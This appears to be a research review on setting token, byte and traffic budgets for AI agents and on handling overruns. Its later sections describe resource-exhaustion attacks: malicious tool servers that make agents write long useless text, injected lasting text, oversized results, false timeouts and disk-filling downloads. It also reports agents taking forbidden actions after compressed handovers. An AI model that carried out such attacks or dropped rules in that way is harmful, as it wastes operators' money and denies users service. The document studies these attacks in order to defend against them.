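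The method sets budgets for subtasks. Chen and colleagues chose the cap for the whole task separately, using another set of tasks, and don't give its value. An operator can apply the same four steps to whole tasks, but has to repeat them after changing the model or its settings. When Ouyang and colleagues reran 69 of their tasks with GPT-5.4's reasoning turned off, the median run fell from 273,000 tokens to 238,000.

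### A coding experiment with and without a contract

Ye and Tan measured the savings and drawbacks of a set of limits by giving 70 programming problems to a pair of agents. One agent wrote code, and the other tested it and either approved it or asked for a revision. The pair attempted each problem once under a contract that set these limits and once without a contract.

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
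|---|---|---|
| Token cap | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum iterations | 6 | 3 |
| Average tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Standard deviation of tokens | About 72,700 | About 3,200 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Average token use was 90% lower with a contract. Without one, the standard deviation was about twice the average, so a few very long runs must account for much of the total. The pair solved 42 problems without a contract and 37 with one. The extra five solutions took about 2.2 million tokens, or 436,000 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a solved problem, as in the example from Ouyang and colleagues.

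Ye and Tan report that the difference in success is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the contract may still have affected success. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs roughly from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 16, and a loss of 16 points would matter to most operators.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the token cap, because the contract also halved the permitted iterations, allowed at most six model calls, and added prompts showing the agents how much of their budget remained. The reported variance implies that no run with a contract used more than about 30,000 tokens, since a single run of 50,000 would have pushed the variance far above the published figure. The cap of 50,000 therefore never stopped a run, so the saving must have come from the other limits and the prompts. The result is little help in deciding how large a token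 cap should be.

### Success rises with the token allowance

On some tasks, a larger budget lets an agent do things that it can't do with a smaller one. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated cyberattacks: a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no special skill.

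The improvement was log-linear, so multiplying the budget by a given factor adds about the same amount of progress at any starting budget. If a tenfold increase adds six steps, a doubling adds about 1.8. AISI observed no plateau. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, which also used 100 million tokens, AISI expected performance to keep improving with more tokens.

The Decoder's news report *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes a broader AISI study of seven benchmarks. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software development, and newer models benefited more than older ones. Models also needed more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer. A budget that is ample for an hour-long task may therefore be far too small for a week-long one.

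A larger token budget doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated different token budgets for two models on hacking exercises. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes. One model reached its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of security challenges, but the study suggests that it was spending tokens without making progress. So running out of tokens doesn't prove that a larger budget would have helped. These results also don't show what would happen at 50 million tokens, or with a stronger model.

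The benefit also depends on the kind of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated how completed runs would have scored under lower budgets. Success on Cybench rose with spending, because agents with larger budgets could typically explore longer and had more chances to recover from mistakes. Extra spending brought no meaningful improvement in a defensive exercise where agents investigated security incidents. According to the study, such agents also need better evidence, such as the right system logs.

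*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* ranked the four runs of each coding problem by cost and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. The costlier runs viewed and edited the same files more often. This doesn't contradict the AISI results, because the comparison doesn't test the effect of a larger budget. An agent that struggles uses more tokens and is also more likely to fail, and a lower cap might only have made it fail sooner.

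A token cap therefore limits an agent's abilities as well as its cost, and an evaluation with a small budget can understate what the agent can do. If a developer tests for dangerous hacking skills with 5 million tokens per task but customers can use 100 million, the test result may not apply to the product. Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing with at least the largest budget users will have and reporting success rates at several budgets to show whether the rate is still rising.

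A cap can also hide differences between strong models or make them measurable. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks a model can reliably complete, measured by how long they would take a human. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's researchers said that without the token cap, success rates would be too high to calculate these estimates reliably. The published estimates therefore describe performance under that cap, and the models may be able to complete much longer tasks with more tokens.

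### Sizing caps on bytes and traffic

None of these studies measured bytes, so it is unclear how much an agent's traffic or disk writes vary between runs. But many tasks have known inputs and outputs, and an operator can often work out a byte cap from those.

Suppose an agent has to read 40 customer files of 2 MB each from a company server and send a 3 MB report to one recipient. The operator allows 5% for headers and leaves room to repeat a quarter of the downloads and to repeat the upload once. Downloads also cause outgoing traffic, because the agent's machine requests the data and acknowledges receiving it. In the PDF download described earlier, this outgoing traffic was 1.6% of the data received.

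| Resource | Calculation | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming traffic | 80 MB of files + 4 MB of headers + 21 MB for repeats | 105 MB |
| Outgoing traffic | 2 × 3.15 MB for the report + 1.7 MB for requests and acknowledgements | 8 MB |
| Bytes written | 100 MB of downloads + 30 MB for ten drafts + 20 MB of temporary files | 150 MB |

The operator can derive the separate allowance for model calls from the token budget. For 2 million input tokens, it would be roughly 8 MB plus formatting overhead.

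The margins in this example are guesses, and the operator should check them against a few recorded runs. The right margin also depends on the purpose of the cap. If incoming traffic only costs money, a generous margin does little damage. The cap on outgoing traffic may also have to limit leaks, and an 8 MB cap would let out four of the 40 customer files, or considerably more if the agent compresses them. If the operator requires approval for a second upload, the cap can fall to about 5 MB. If the report is as large as the customer files, a cap can't protect them at all, and the operator has to restrict where the agent can send data.

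Some tasks, such as researching a question on the web, have no fixed list of inputs. For these, the operator can record successful runs and take a high quantile of the bytes, as with tokens. The right budget also depends on which bytes are counted. If the agent downloads 500 MB of pages, requests and acknowledgements may add up to about 8 MB of outgoing packets, even though the agent has nothing to upload. A firewall quota would have to allow those 8 MB, and the agent could fill any unused part with private data. A gateway that counts only the content of requests can have a cap of 0.5 MB if the agent visits 500 pages and each request contains 1 KB.

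## What should happen when the budget runs low or runs out?

One run in 20 will still exceed a cap that covers 95% of runs, so the operator has to decide beforehand what happens then. Ye and Tan borrow a distinction from real-time computing between hard limits, which end the work when exceeded, and soft limits, which let it continue in a reduced form. An operator can combine the two by setting a hard limit at the cap and one or more soft limits below it.

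| Response | What it preserves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | The cap | Leaves work half done, possibly in a harmful state |
| Warning at a threshold | A chance to finish or save in time | Comes too late, or nobody acts on it |
| Slower service | Time for a person to step in | Doesn't lower the total, and slow calls may time out |
| Cheaper model | Money | Doesn't save tokens, and the model may be too weak |
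| Reserve for saving and reporting | Finished work and a record of it | Is too small, or ordinary work uses it up |
| Request to a person | Useful work that needs more than expected | The task waits, or the person approves everything |

### A database migration stopped halfway

Suppose an agent has to move the addresses of 10 million customers from an old database table to a new one and then switch the company's software to the new table. It works in 100 equal batches and deletes each batch from the old table after copying it. The token budget runs out after batch 60. Six million addresses are now in the new table and four million in the old one, so neither version of the software can find them all. Stopping kept the agent within its budget, but failed deliveries could cost the company far more than the last 40 batches would have.

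A safer plan deletes nothing until the end. The agent copies every batch, compares the two tables, switches the software to the new table, and removes the old one only after a trial period. In the meantime, the software has to record address changes in both tables. If the budget runs out during the copying, the old software still works, and the company has lost only some tokens and disk space. Each batch should also be a transaction, which the database either completes or undoes as a whole, so that a stop in the middle of batch 61 doesn't leave a partial batch.

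A checkpoint after each batch lets a later run continue from there, but it has to include the agent's notes as well as the database. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, saves both in its checkpoints and restores them together after an attack. If an operator restored only the database, to its state after batch 40, the agent's notes would still list 60 batches as complete, and the agent would skip two million addresses.

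Restoring a checkpoint can't undo a sent email or payment, and it doesn't recover the tokens already used. Before a risky step, the gateway should therefore check that the remaining budget covers both the step and its reversal. If switching the software takes 60,000 tokens and switching back takes 40,000, an agent with 80,000 left should stop before the switch.

The operator also has to decide what a stop applies to. If the agent has started a script that copies the batches, refusing further model calls doesn't stop the script, which continues with nobody checking its errors. A cap on bytes written could stop the script while the agent still has plenty of tokens. The plan has to be safe to interrupt no matter which budget runs out first.

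After a confirmed attack, *SafeHarness* removes an agent's tools in stages, starting with the destructive ones, then network access, then the ability to run programs, until the agent can only read. An operator could tie similar stages to the remaining budget, so that the agent doesn't start irreversible work when less than 20% is left. The stages would need exceptions, because an agent may need a destructive tool to clean up after itself.

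### Warnings, slower service and cheaper models

A warning at 80% of the budget can come when less than 20% of the turns remain. The hundred-turn run from the first section uses 10.4 million tokens and reaches 80% of that on turn 90, because the later calls are larger. Dividing the remaining budget by the quote for the next call gives a better warning, since it shows roughly how many calls the agent can still make.

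AWS recommends slowing agents down when high use continues through the day, and cutting off individual sessions that run out of control. Slowing a task doesn't reduce the number of tokens it needs. If an agent with 2 million tokens left drops from 200,000 tokens a minute to 20,000, its budget lasts 100 minutes instead of 10. The extra 90 minutes help if someone is available to look at the task, but otherwise the agent reaches the same cap later.

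Switching to a cheaper model makes a dollar budget last longer but not a token budget, and switching late can even raise the cost. After turn 50 of the same run, the next call sends 105,000 input tokens, 103,000 of them cached. With cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, the call costs as much as 12,300 full-price tokens. A model at half the price has none of this text cached, so its first call costs as much as 52,500 tokens at the original model's full price. Counting only input, the switch saves nothing overall until the eighth call, so an agent with enough money for only three more calls should stay with its current model.

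The cheaper model may also be unable to do the work. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had models repair short faulty programs under different token caps. The smaller of their two models succeeded in 4 of 36 runs without a cap and in none of 108 runs with one.

### A reserve for saving and reporting

A reserve is the part of the budget set aside for the agent's last calls, in which it saves its work, cleans up and reports what remains to be done. The gateway has to keep the reserve separate, or ordinary calls will use it up. The reserve also has to be larger than one might expect, because each closing call normally includes the whole history.

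After the hundredth turn, another call sends 205,000 input tokens, so with an output limit of 16,000 it could use up to 221,000 tokens. Three closing calls could use up to 669,000, about 6% of what the run has already used. For a ten-turn run that has used 140,000 tokens, three closing calls could use up to 129,000. The 10–15% reserve that Ye and Tan suggest would be ample for the hundred-turn run but far too small for the ten-turn run. Lowering the output limit and shortening the history both reduce the reserve needed.

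Shortening the history can also lead an agent to break rules. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested how well rules survive when one agent hands work over to another. When the second agent received the original state directly, it took no forbidden actions in 48 episodes. It took forbidden actions in 54% of episodes after an ordinary handover and in 83% after a compressed one. In a related test, forbidden actions fell from 81% to zero when the label telling the agent to stop was restored. In the migration, a summary might record that 60 batches are complete but omit the rule against deleting the old table before someone has checked the new one.

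When Chen and colleagues' system moves from one subtask to the next, a program fills in the handover from structured fields by fixed rules. This uses no model tokens because no model has to write a summary. If the required information exceeds the permitted length, the program rejects the handover or treats it as an exception rather than silently dropping permissions or unfinished duties. A program could save a stopped task in the same way, even when the agent has no tokens left.

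### Should the agent know its budget?

An agent that knows its budget could plan its work and save it before the budget runs out. Early experiments stated the limit in the prompt and relied on the model to follow it. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), Han, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini an arithmetic problem that it solved in 258 output tokens without a limit. It used 86 tokens when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. Reasonable limits, estimated separately for each question, still cut token use by 67% on average and reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

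*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that search the web. Each agent could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages, and the run ended when either allowance was gone. After every tool result, a component called Budget Tracker added a note with the number of calls used and remaining. Accuracy rose by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets.

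The main problem in these tests was that agents stopped too early. Without the tracker, raising the allowance from 30 to 100 calls per tool increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's searches only from 13.8 to 14.2 per question. With the tracker and an allowance of 10, the model answered 12.8% of questions correctly at 6.8 cents per question, about as many as with an allowance of 100 and no tracker (12.6% at 9.9 cents). At an allowance of 10, however, adding the tracker raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents because the agent used more of its allowance.

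Liu and colleagues also built a larger system, BATS, which uses the remaining allowance to plan searches and to decide whether to pursue a promising answer or try another path. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100 calls per tool, it correctly answered 24.6% of the questions in one set, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent. Part of that gain came from starting new attempts until the allowance ran out; BATS scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its own check.

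None of these comparisons included a neutral message in place of the budget. Nabi and colleagues added that control. In their main test, a model attempted 136 repairs four times in each of five conditions, with a cap of 1,532 tokens:

| Condition | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Cap stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced, nothing said | 53.5% | 630 |
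| Cap enforced, neutral sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Agents that knew the cap but could exceed it used six times the permitted amount on average. When the cap was enforced, stating it seemed to help compared with saying nothing, but no more than an unrelated sentence saying that the task was part of a batch (difference −2.8 points, 95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). A countdown after every turn also did no better than a neutral message.

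This result may not hold in many other settings. The tasks were short, the model was a compressed open one, and the cap allowed only about two attempts, so the agent had little to plan. Nabi and colleagues also note that an agent can count its remaining tool calls but can't reliably estimate its tokens, which may explain why Liu and colleagues saw a benefit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) addresses this problem with a prompt that shows, after each step, how many tokens that step used and how many remain.

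Longer tasks show the same weakness. In the labelling benchmark by Sonthalia and colleagues, many agents ran out of their 5 million tokens even though they were told the budget. When the researchers still stated the budget but let agents exceed it, some of these agents produced much better results. They had failed to plan their work to fit the budget. Others still did poorly because they made bad decisions.

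Telling an agent its budget therefore can't replace enforcing it. It is still worth telling the agent when only the reserve is left, because otherwise it won't know when to save its work.

### Can an agent tell what it still needs?

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software bugs and a simulated warehouse. The warehouse had budgets for money, time and storage space, while the other tasks limited tokens or turns. Each model first did each task without a budget. The researchers then replayed the run and, after each turn, asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible.

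The estimates were too low more often than too high for all 20 combinations of model and task type. On the software bugs, the estimated range contained the true amount between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time, depending on the model. Models that solved more tasks were only slightly better at judging their budgets. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

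Although these alarms came late, stopping each run the first time the model called the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most tokens but also raised the most false alarms, calling the task impossible at 6.6% of the points checked in successful runs. The rate was 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, which saved the least.

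These savings don't count the tokens used to ask the questions, because Lin and colleagues asked them in separate replays. In live use, a separate question after every turn would send the whole history again and roughly double the input tokens. Asking every tenth turn would use fewer tokens but catch failures later.

Training raised a small model's accuracy in recognising whether a box puzzle was still solvable from 25.5% to about 90%. Its estimated ranges for the tokens it needed improved less and contained the true amount only 47% of the time. An agent's judgment that a task is impossible can therefore be a useful reason to pause it, but its estimate of the tokens it needs is a poor basis for setting a reserve or granting an increase.

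### A recovery pool for interrupted work

Some interrupted tasks need only a few more tokens to finish. But if every interruption brought extra tokens, an attacker could trigger interruptions to get more. Chen and colleagues therefore set aside 10% of the whole task's cap as a recovery pool when the task begins. All its subtasks share the pool and can make at most three recovery attempts between them. The pool is never refilled, and failed attempts count toward the limit.

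With a cap of 1 million tokens, ordinary work gets 900,000 and recovery gets 100,000. If two recovery attempts use 45,000 and 30,000 tokens, 25,000 remain for recovery. A third attempt can't start if its first call is quoted at 30,000 tokens, even though the limit on attempts would allow it.

A subtask can enter recovery if it has used up its ordinary budget, become stuck in a loop or met a temporary fault. The system first suspends ordinary work and checks what the interrupted calls did. In the migration, it would check the database to see whether batch 61 had gone through. The system keeps completed operations and may retry those it has confirmed didn't run. If it can't determine an operation's outcome, it doesn't repeat it. The agent then resumes with a new history that contains only verified information.

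Chen and colleagues tested recovery under three attacks that waste tokens, using a Qwen model:

| Attack | Tasks solved with recovery | Tasks solved without recovery | Subtasks completed after entering recovery | Share of pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted text that stays in the history | 58% | 21% | 77% | 39% |
| Oversized tool results | 64% | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| False timeout errors | 55% | 31% | 59% | 32% |

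The gains are large, but they also show how much useful work the other limits interrupt under attack. At the highest intensity of the first attack, an agent with none of these defences solved 57% of tasks, compared with 43% for the full system, but used 29% more tokens. Under the most intense false errors, the full system solved 48% and the agent without the defences solved 43%.

The last column gives totals over all runs, so some runs may have used their whole pool while others used none of it. Chen and colleagues don't report results for other pool sizes or numbers of attempts, so it's unclear whether a 10% pool and three attempts are good choices.

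*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) divides the allowance by type of recovery, with separate counters for retries, new plans, substitute tools and switches to a stronger model, as well as limits on time and cost. This prevents repeated retries from using up the chances to try a different plan, but the operator has to set six limits.

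### Asking a person for more

When the reserve and the recovery pool aren't enough, the agent can ask for a larger budget, but it must not be able to grant the increase itself. Who should decide depends on what the budget protects. Whoever pays for the task can approve more tokens, but someone responsible for the data must approve sending more of it out.

That person needs to see:

- how much the task has used, according to the ledger
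- which parts are finished, according to an independent check
- how much more the agent wants, and what for
- what happens if the task stops now
- how many increases it has already had

For an upload, the person also needs to see the files and the recipient, because a request for "20 MB more" looks the same whether the data is a report or a customer list.

If the provider deletes the cached history while the agent waits for an answer, the provider will charge full price for that history on the next call. The agent should therefore ask while it still has enough budget to save its work, and the task should remain stopped if nobody answers.

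Each request for more budget can look reasonable when most of the money is already spent and the agent says it is nearly finished. But agents tend to underestimate what they still need, so another request may soon follow. If a person grants 20% more each time, ten approvals raise the cap to 6.2 times its original size. To limit this, the operator can fix the number and size of increases in advance and require a more senior person to approve anything beyond them. If reviewers grant 99 of 100 requests within seconds, either the cap is probably too low for the work or nobody is checking the requests.

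Organisations that cap AI use have published little evidence, and most of it concerns daily limits for employees. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple is limiting its engineers to $200 of AI tokens a day. The advertising agency PMG allows $50 a day. Employees who reach the limit more than once may get a larger budget or advice on using other models. Roast, another agency, gives staff a set number of tokens and raises individual limits in busy periods. Its head of innovation said the cap had stopped some people from using AI for repetitive tasks better suited to other software.

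At Brainlabs, an employee who reaches a spending limit reviews their work with their department head, who moves them to the next tier if it is good. Digiday gives no figures on how often managers refuse or whether spending fell. An operator could similarly review an agent's finished batches or tested code before granting it more tokens. AWS also recommends an earlier cost review, before an operator gives an agent expensive tools or a more powerful model.

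## How do overruns happen, by accident and by attack?

A request for more budget may mean that the task is hard or that something has gone wrong. Ordinary software faults cause many overruns, and an attacker can provoke most of these faults. *Token Budgets* catalogues 63 confirmed incidents of accidental overrun, dating from 2023 to April 2026, in 21 projects for building or running agents.

### Accidents in public bug reports

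Khan collected the cases from GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars that either offered some limit on cost or tokens or had a report of overspending among their issues. He searched the issues for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and found about 950 candidates. A language model filtered them, Khan read what remained, and 76 stayed in the catalogue. A later manual search added 33 more.

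The full catalogue has 110 entries. Apart from the 63 incidents, there are 28 cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and 5 borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 by cause:

| Cause | Entries | Projects | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | 12 | The agent keeps repeating a failing step |
| Poor cost information | 22 | 9 | The software reports usage wrongly or not at all |
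| Growing context | 13 | 7 | A loop or another component sends ever more text |
| Storage amplification | 13 | 5 | Khan gives only the name |
| No working budget | 12 | 6 | A limit on total spending is missing or broken |
| Delegation | 11 | 6 | Sub-agents overspend a shared balance |
| Ignored settings | 6 | 3 | Options meant for the provider never reach it |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | A media file becomes a very long input |

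One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150, which makes up most of the money lost across the catalogue. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was stuck in a loop compressing its own history. A second report of the same fault cites at least ten similar reports filed between August and December 2025. Such a loop can cost more than resending the uncompressed history.

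A single call can cause an overrun. In the LangChain framework, one image converted to text came to 254,201 input tokens, about 31 times as many as would fit. In Mastra, another framework, a component that observes the agent and takes notes used up to 2 million tokens in one call. A budget that counted only the agent's own calls would not have included those tokens. Limits can also be too low. An example in Pydantic AI's documentation fails because it exceeds its own default token limit.

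Developers often fixed these faults within a day or two of the first report, but Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before it cost a user money. This is unsurprising, since people rarely file bug reports about overruns they prevented.

### Why the catalogue can't show how common overruns are

A second person classified the reports independently, and Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

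κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of reports on which the two raters agreed and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the status of a report, the labels were fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement and feature request. The raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89.4%. Given how often each label occurs, chance would produce about 35%, so kappa is 0.837, which is high.

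The counts by cause are rough, because kappa for the cause of a report was only 0.44. The raters agreed fairly well on poor cost information (0.78) and on images and other media (0.65), but much less on the rest. Many incidents also have more than one cause. For example, if a framework ignores a setting that limits retries and the agent then retries endlessly, the report fits two rows of the table.

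The high kappa doesn't confirm the figure of 63, because Khan got that number from a separate grouping that the second rater did not check. He also warns that the line between an incident and a feature request depends on convention. A user who asks "Can we control the cost?" may have just lost money or may be planning ahead.

More importantly, the catalogue doesn't record how many tasks ran without trouble, so it can't show how often overruns happen. Khan also chose projects partly because they had budget problems, and left out commercial products with private bug trackers, such as the programming tool Cursor. The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of people using agents also rose.

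To test whether his choice of projects had produced the pattern, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects that he had picked without searching for cost problems. He found candidate reports in 12 of them, so overruns are not limited to the original 21. But he was the only rater, and he had read the whole discussion for only about 25 of the 63 candidates (by coincidence, the same total as before). The result shows that many projects have had at least one such report, but it doesn't measure how often agents overrun in use.

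### Downloads that fill a disk

Khan's incidents mostly concern money spent on models. *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by Luo, Dai and colleagues, examines how 20 widely used open-source agents manage memory and disk space. It groups what an agent stores by when the agent releases it: after one request, at the end of the session, or never.

One of the agents downloads files for work such as literature reviews. It stops each download after 30 seconds, which Luo and colleagues estimate allows about 300 MB, and limits the number of requests per session, but it never deletes the files. Someone who opens 1,000 sessions and downloads 300 MB in each leaves 300 GB on the disk without breaking either limit. Once the disk is full, the agent stops working for everyone. Ordinary use could also fill the disk, but more slowly.

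A budget for bytes written wouldn't prevent this if each session counted as a new task. The operator needs a limit on resident bytes across all sessions and a rule for deleting old files. Luo and colleagues explain that developers leave these out because they can't predict which files the agent will need later, and because a strict limit might stop a literature review before the agent has all the papers.

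To find such faults, Luo and colleagues built AgentDoS, which searches an agent's source code for operations that store data and works out when the agent releases that data. A language model then writes requests meant to trigger those operations, and the tool refines the requests while watching whether the agent stops responding. AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 16 of the 20 agents, and 15 of them have entries in CVE, the public register of security flaws. The tests show that such attacks are possible, but not that anyone has carried them out.

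### How an outsider provokes an overrun

An attacker often needs no access to the agent's program or account to cause an overrun. Controlling something the agent reads, such as a web page, a database record or a tool's reply, can be enough. Chen and colleagues consider three ways to do this. The attacker can add text that stays in the history, so that the operator pays for it again on later calls. The attacker can also make one tool result enormous, or return false errors so that the agent keeps retrying a step that would have worked.

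The attack is hard to notice because the agent may still complete its task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious tool server. When the agent calls the tool, the server keeps replying that the work is still in progress and that another call is needed, and it gets the agent to write long, useless text in each call. After a set number of calls, the server returns the real result, so the user gets a correct answer and the bill is the only sign of the attack.

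The attack raised Mistral Large's average output on one set of questions from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, a factor of 658. The smallest increase among the six models was about 65-fold. On another set, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 81,830 tokens. The attack produced long runs that still ended in the right answer on 96.2% of queries, compared with a 98.1% success rate for the model with an honest server. Zhou and colleagues report that common filters and monitors seldom detected the attack.

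The test capped each response at 16,384 tokens, so the average attacked query needed at least four responses. None of them had to exceed this per-action limit.

The factor of 658 is so large partly because the original queries needed only one tool and a short answer. At $10 per million output tokens, the attack raises the cost of a query from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents, which matters to an operator with a million queries a day but not to someone who asks one question. Zhou and colleagues ran the attack on a simulator made from an existing agent framework, not on products in use. But the factor covers only output, so it leaves out the cost of resending a longer history.

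The attack can also harm other users. It filled 35–74% of the GPU memory that stores already processed text, and it used 100 to 560 times as much energy as normal. An operator that runs its own hardware can therefore run short of capacity even though it pays no provider for usage.

Attackers can also make a model produce more reasoning than it needs. *OTora*, a framework for testing agents against this kind of attack, increased reasoning tokens up to tenfold in agents that shop, handle email or operate a computer. The agents also became about ten times slower, while their accuracy stayed close to normal.

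SC Media reports that "unbounded consumption" rose from tenth place in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications to sixth in 2026. The ranking reflects security specialists' concern, not a count of attacks. Forcepoint, a security company, simulated a research agent reading a source that kept suggesting further topics. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a recursion limit and an automatic stop, it made one call for $0.02.

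The $10 figure comes from Forcepoint's own assumptions of a maximum of 500 calls and a price of 2 cents per call. The company told SC Media that it hadn't yet seen a real case of this attack. Any limit that stops almost all research would save money, but the article doesn't report whether the protected agent produced a useful answer after its single call.

OWASP's category also covers attackers who steal an access key and run up the bill directly. A task budget doesn't stop them because their calls never pass through the gateway. Forcepoint recommends a hard spending cap on each key to limit these attacks. Its researcher Jyotika Singh adds that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work, so an overrun may go unnoticed even when the data is available.

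### A defence tested against three attacks

Chen and colleagues measured how well their budgets and gateway work under attack. They used 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Most of the tasks involve airline bookings, retail orders, telephone service or banking. The baseline agent had the same list of subtasks, tools, and limits on steps and time, but no budgets, gateway, checks on completed work or recovery procedure.

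At the highest intensity, each attack worked as follows:

- Lasting text: up to four messages of 128 KiB each, added to the conversation after tool calls.
- Oversized result: one tool result with 512 KiB of added text.
- False timeouts: four error messages of 256 bytes each, with the real tool never receiving the calls.

Without an attack, both agents solved 76% of the tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash and used about 180,000 tokens per task. Under the strongest attacks, the results with the same model were:

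| Attack | Tokens per task without defence | With defence | Saving | Change in success due to defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting text | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% to 43% |
| Oversized result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| False timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% to 48% |

The defence works best against oversized results. As the added text grew from 64 to 512 KiB, the undefended agent's token use more than tripled, while the defended agent's stayed between 201,000 and 219,000 tokens. At 512 KiB, the undefended agent used 733,000 more tokens than in a clean run. That much text is roughly 131,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, so the increase is equivalent to sending all of it between five and six times.

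The test of lasting text was probably milder than it sounds. Four messages of 128 KiB also come to about 131,000 tokens, even if the agent sends each only once, but the undefended agent's use rose by just 95,000. Many tasks may have received fewer than four messages, or the messages may not have stayed in the history for long. An attack whose text remained for dozens of calls would use many more tokens.

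With the second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the savings were similar. Tokens per task fell from about 720,000 to 186,000 with oversized results, from 221,000 to 189,000 with lasting text, and from 180,000 to 165,000 with false timeouts. But the defended agent solved fewer tasks than the baseline under both the strongest false timeouts and the strongest lasting text. The five-point gain with Qwen may therefore be specific to that model, or due to chance, since it amounts to about six tasks.

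Small samples also make the results on tasks without attacks less certain. With Qwen, the overall rate did not change, but it rose by 10 points on airline tasks and fell by 5 points on retail tasks. There were only 20 airline tasks, so the 10-point gain amounts to two tasks. Token use rose by 9% on telephone service tasks and fell by 20% on banking tasks. The totals suggest that the defence does little harm in normal use, but 127 tasks are too few to rule out a drop of several points in the overall rate.

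Chen and colleagues used the same fixed attacks on both agents. They didn't test an attacker who knows the defence and adjusts to it, for example by keeping every result just under the size limit.

### A cap turns lost money into lost service

The fall from 57% to 43% shows the main weakness of a budget under attack. Suppose a task needs N tokens, the attacker adds W tokens of waste, and the budget is B tokens. If N + W ≤ B, the task finishes and the operator pays for the waste. If N + W > B, the operator loses at most B tokens but gets no result. An attacker can therefore make the task fail by wasting more than B − N tokens.

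If a task needs 180,000 tokens and has a budget of 300,000, an attacker must waste 120,000 tokens to stop it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one result with 64 KiB of added text raised the undefended agent's use by 106,000 tokens, which is close to that amount. A larger budget makes the task harder to stop, but it also lets the attacker waste more money. With a budget of 600,000, the attacker must waste 420,000 tokens to stop the task, and the operator may have to pay for them.

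Whether the defence was worthwhile under lasting text depends on the value of a finished task. Over 100 tasks, it saved about 6.2 million tokens, but the agents solved 14 fewer tasks. That is a saving of roughly 440,000 tokens for each task lost, or 88 cents at $2 per million tokens. A completed booking or refund is probably worth more than that to most companies. The defence also didn't make the work more efficient, since the agents used about 482,000 tokens per solved task without it and 495,000 with it. Under false timeouts, the same figure fell from 508,000 to 432,000, so the defence doesn't always save money only by solving fewer tasks.

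This comparison somewhat understates the value of budgets, because the attacks in the experiment stopped on their own after at most four injections. A real attacker could keep going, and the loss without a cap could then be many times larger. The cap is mainly there to limit that loss, which may justify failing a few tasks.

The malicious server that Zhou and colleagues tested leaves the operator a similar choice. If a query that normally needs 87 output tokens had a budget of 5,000, the attack would end at less than a tenth of its usual length. But the server withholds the genuine result until the last call, so the user would get no answer. Without the budget, the user gets a correct answer at hundreds of times the normal price.

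Some attackers only want the task to fail. *Breaking Agents*, a 2025 study, misled agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions and caused failure rates above 80% in several scenarios. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, four false timeouts totaling 1 KB lowered the undefended agent's success rate from 76% to 43% but raised its token use by only 22%. A token budget can't prevent this kind of damage because the attack uses so few tokens.

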